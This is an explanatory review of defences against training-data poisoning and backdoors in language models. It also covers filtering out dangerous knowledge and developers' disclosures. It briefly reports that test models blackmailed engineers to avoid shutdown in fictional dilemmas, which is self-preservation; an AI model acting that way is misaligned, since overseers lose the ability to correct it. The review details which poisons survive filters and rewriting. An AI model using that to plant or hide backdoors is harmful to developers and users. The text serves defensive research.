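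Quality filters are better at removing text that looks like nonsense than at removing fluent comments. They rejected all of the crafted text in the *Winter Soldier* experiment on indirect poisoning. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the comments' survival, probably because the filters score whole pages.

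Anomaly detectors look for examples that differ from the rest of a dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model reveal private training data. It ran each detector on the questions, the answers and both together, and also had a language model judge every pair for relevance, safety and privacy. Most of these setups found none of the poisoned examples, which read like normal questions and answers. In similar tests by Draganov and colleagues, word counts and a model judge stopped standard attacks, but none of 11 defences reliably stopped the researchers' own.

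A more promising idea is to look for what poisoned examples have in common. They all have to push the model in the same direction, so they should share a pattern even if each one looks normal. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses this idea to filter collections of captioned images, without needing to know how much of the data is poisoned. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 configurations and kept much more clean data than some competing defences. However, it still removes examples from collections that contain no poison, and attackers who know about it may be able to evade it. Captioned images are also very different from a web-scale text corpus.

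Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison in documents that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to get past the filters for 250 to remain poisoned after rewriting.

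| Planted text | Documents tested | Poison kept | Documents needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% | about 21,000 |
| A question repeated after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% | about 25,000 |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | 6.7% | about 3,700 |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% | about 380 |

The figures in the first two rows are rough because only three documents survived in each. The 6.7% in the third row is the share of documents in which the trigger survived. The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, so rewriting would break most of these backdoors but leave harmful text in the corpus.

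Rewriting works against poison that depends on exact strings, since a good paraphrase removes unusual strings, but it fails against claims because it is supposed to preserve meaning. It would therefore probably not remove the rule from the documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues, which stated it in ordinary prose. Graf and colleagues measured only what remained in the rewritten text and did not train a model on it. The effect can persist even when the text looks clean, as it did after paraphrasing in tests by Draganov and colleagues. Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it would take roughly 8% of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text.

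Developers could also put the least trusted data early in training, so that the model has time to forget it. In *Hubble*, a small model retained no measurable trace of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks mostly failed when the poison came first. But in OLMo 2 1B, early documents left traces about as strong as late ones did. None of these experiments tested a backdoor planted early in pretraining. The safest conclusion is that it helps to use only well-checked sources at the end of training, which takes little effort because that stage uses much less text.

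Corrective post-training quickly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoors, but a developer has to know which behaviour to correct. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would have given a developer no reason to look for the planted command.

### Measures that are mostly proposals

Hu and colleagues recommend paying attention to where data comes from, for example by preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. This makes sense, but using fewer documents from a doubtful source removes clean text at the same rate as poison, on average. Using only a quarter of them works like a filter with 75% recall that also discards 75% of the clean text. If the source contained 1,000 poisoned documents, about 250 would remain. Reaching 90% recall this way means discarding 90% of the source.

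Giving more weight to trusted sources also gives more weight to any bad documents in them. If a developer repeats an encyclopedia four times in the training data, 63 bad articles produce about 250 exposures. Repeats may be less effective than different documents at implanting a behaviour, but trusted sources that anyone can edit still need more checking as their weight increases.

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers process web pages, but they tested none of them. The first is to separate comments from the main text, then remove them or filter them more strictly. This seems the most useful, because it targets the route they studied and affects only the small share of pages that have comments. It would discard more useful text on discussion sites, where users' answers are the main content. It would also not protect against pages that the attacker owns.

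The second is to flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The third is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this would raise many false alarms on its own. It would also miss poison already present at the first crawl. Comparing new comments across sites would make the method more informative, since similar comments appearing on thousands of unrelated sites in the same month would be suspicious even if each one looked normal.

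Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. About four fifths of the open comment forms that Graf and colleagues found were on WordPress sites, so changing WordPress's default settings could close much of this route. AI developers have no control over those settings, but site owners already have a reason to act because they do not want spam.

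Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and ask a person to confirm risky commands. None of these precautions requires finding the trigger. They are suited to backdoors that produce a dangerous command, but they would not detect a slanted answer about two companies.

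### Why checking one dataset at a time can fail

Companies assemble training data from many sources, and different teams or suppliers may check each one. If a backdoor's success depends on the total number of poisoned documents, limiting the number in each source is not enough. Ten sources with 50 poisoned documents each would all pass a limit of 100, but together they would contain 500.

Testing each dataset by training a model on it can also miss poisoned data, because a dataset that is harmless alone may not be harmless in a mixture. Clarke and colleagues found that training on poisoned examples alone had no visible effect, but adding clean examples to them produced a backdoor. An auditor would have to train a model on the poisoned data together with the data that will surround it in training, then test that model with the trigger, which the auditor does not know.

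Removing bad examples from a training mixture can fail to remove the behaviour, for a related reason. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher model, which had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts did not.

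Nobody had poisoned this data, but the result fits the earlier explanation of behaviours that need no trigger. Deleting some examples leaves others that teach the same trait, and replacement examples counteract these by teaching the opposite. For a developer who distrusts a supplier's data, good replacement examples may help more than a stricter filter.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its documents

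If a finished model misbehaves, a developer can try to find the training documents responsible. This is easiest when the documents openly show the behaviour. Rosser and colleagues note that it can then be enough to have a language model read them and pick out the likely causes. The search is much harder when many documents each contribute a little and none shows the behaviour.

More technical methods estimate how much each training example pushed the model towards a given behaviour. They usually compute gradients, which is slow for a large dataset. *Concept Influence*, from the research group FAR.AI, found approximations that run more than 20 times faster and remained competitive when the training data closely resembled the test situations. A backdoor planted in web pages and triggered in a coding agent would not meet that condition.

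All these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has noticed, so they are no use against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed. They could help a developer clean a corpus after an incident and avoid repeating the problem in the next model.

### Removing unwanted knowledge

Some developers filter training data to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. A few hundred documents that slip past the filter might be enough to teach the model about it anyway.

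Results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest this does not necessarily happen. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with the biology documents either left in or filtered out. In one test, the models rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the filtered ones 24.4% to 26.8%, about what guessing would give. Average scores on general tests changed by less than two percentage points.

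The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, they resisted learning it more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Those protections failed quickly even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. However, filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers much less protection when a model can search the web.

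A filter with 98% recall still lets through one target document in 50. In a corpus with a million target documents, 20,000 would remain, which is 80 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Yet the models learned little from whatever remained after filtering, probably because a subject consists of thousands of separate facts, each left with only a few mentions, whereas poisoned documents all repeat the same link between trigger and behaviour.

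Later research suggests that broad subjects are hard to filter out completely. *DETER* (2026) tried to remove medicine from a pretraining corpus. The filter setting that best balanced missed documents against false alarms would have left in 15% of the medical documents, so the experiment used a stricter setting that removed 20% of all tokens. The paper also reports that a model quickly gets better at predicting text on a filtered subject when even a few documents on it get through.

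Documents that the filter missed made less difference in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning restored the missing knowledge in 350 steps after a strict filter and 325 after a weaker one. These results are compatible because a model can pick up a field's vocabulary and style from a few documents without learning its details. A developer may therefore be able to withhold specific dangerous facts even when the filter misses enough documents to defeat an attempt to remove a whole field.

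Filtering may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering out a subject reduced performance on it more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

Other methods do not require discarding every unwanted document. *DETER* trains the model during pretraining to become worse at predicting unwanted documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* confines the unwanted knowledge to certain parameters and then deletes those parameters. The resulting model resisted relearning for 350 steps, as long as a strictly filtered model did. Anthropic has studied placing such knowledge in separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. These methods still need examples of the unwanted text, so they do not solve the problem of poison that developers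 have not identified.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. If that distinction is right, a backdoor with a rare trigger is more like knowledge, because only a small set of documents in the corpus supplies it. Removing those documents should then prevent the backdoor, if the developer can find them.

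### Adding text to improve behaviour

A few hundred documents might also be enough to implant a good behaviour, if that many can implant a bad one. The corrective examples in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are the clearest case of this, but they changed one narrow behaviour and came at the end of training.

Developers want to implant broader behaviours, such as acting ethically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests during the training of Claude 4 revealed harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, where some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, Anthropic now uses stories in which Claude does the right thing in difficult moral situations. That alone does not show how many such stories a model needs.

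The earlier results suggest that a small number of stories of good behaviour scattered through pretraining would do little. A good general disposition has no rare trigger, and ordinary web text is full of contrary examples, so the share of good examples probably matters more than their number. The same stories should have more effect late in training or in post-training, where they make up a larger share. They should also work better if the model has already learned a clear version of the character it is supposed to play, just as 90 examples were enough to bring out a persona that a model had already learned.

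Adding text can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of the biology papers, hoping that training on them would make the real knowledge harder to recover. The false papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models better at guessing in biology tests, and that, because they were written one at a time, they did not form a coherent false account.

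### Official guidance and developers' disclosures

The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends checking downloaded data against hashes published by its provider. It also mentions filtering, but warns that poison may be very difficult to find in a large corpus. Checking hashes does not detect documents that were poisoned before the provider computed the hashes, as is the case with comments and propaganda in a web archive.

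Draganov and colleagues say that 2025 guidance from the OWASP Foundation, a software security organization, gives the impression that checking datasets could prevent poisoning. In addition to these checks, they recommend tracking where data comes from, looking for patterns across a whole dataset and auditing the trained model. In their own tests, model audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, but worked less well when the behaviour needed a trigger.

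O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked that it worked. The statements also didn't address poisoning, and a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to remove a harmless-looking document that links a rare phrase to an odd response.

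Open projects such as Olmo publish their data sources and filters. Graf and colleagues point out that this helps attackers plan, but it also made it possible to measure how much planted text would get through. Outsiders cannot estimate that figure for closed models. Developers could make an estimate possible, without revealing a filter's rules, by inserting harmless marked documents at the start of their pipeline and publishing the fraction that reaches the final corpus.
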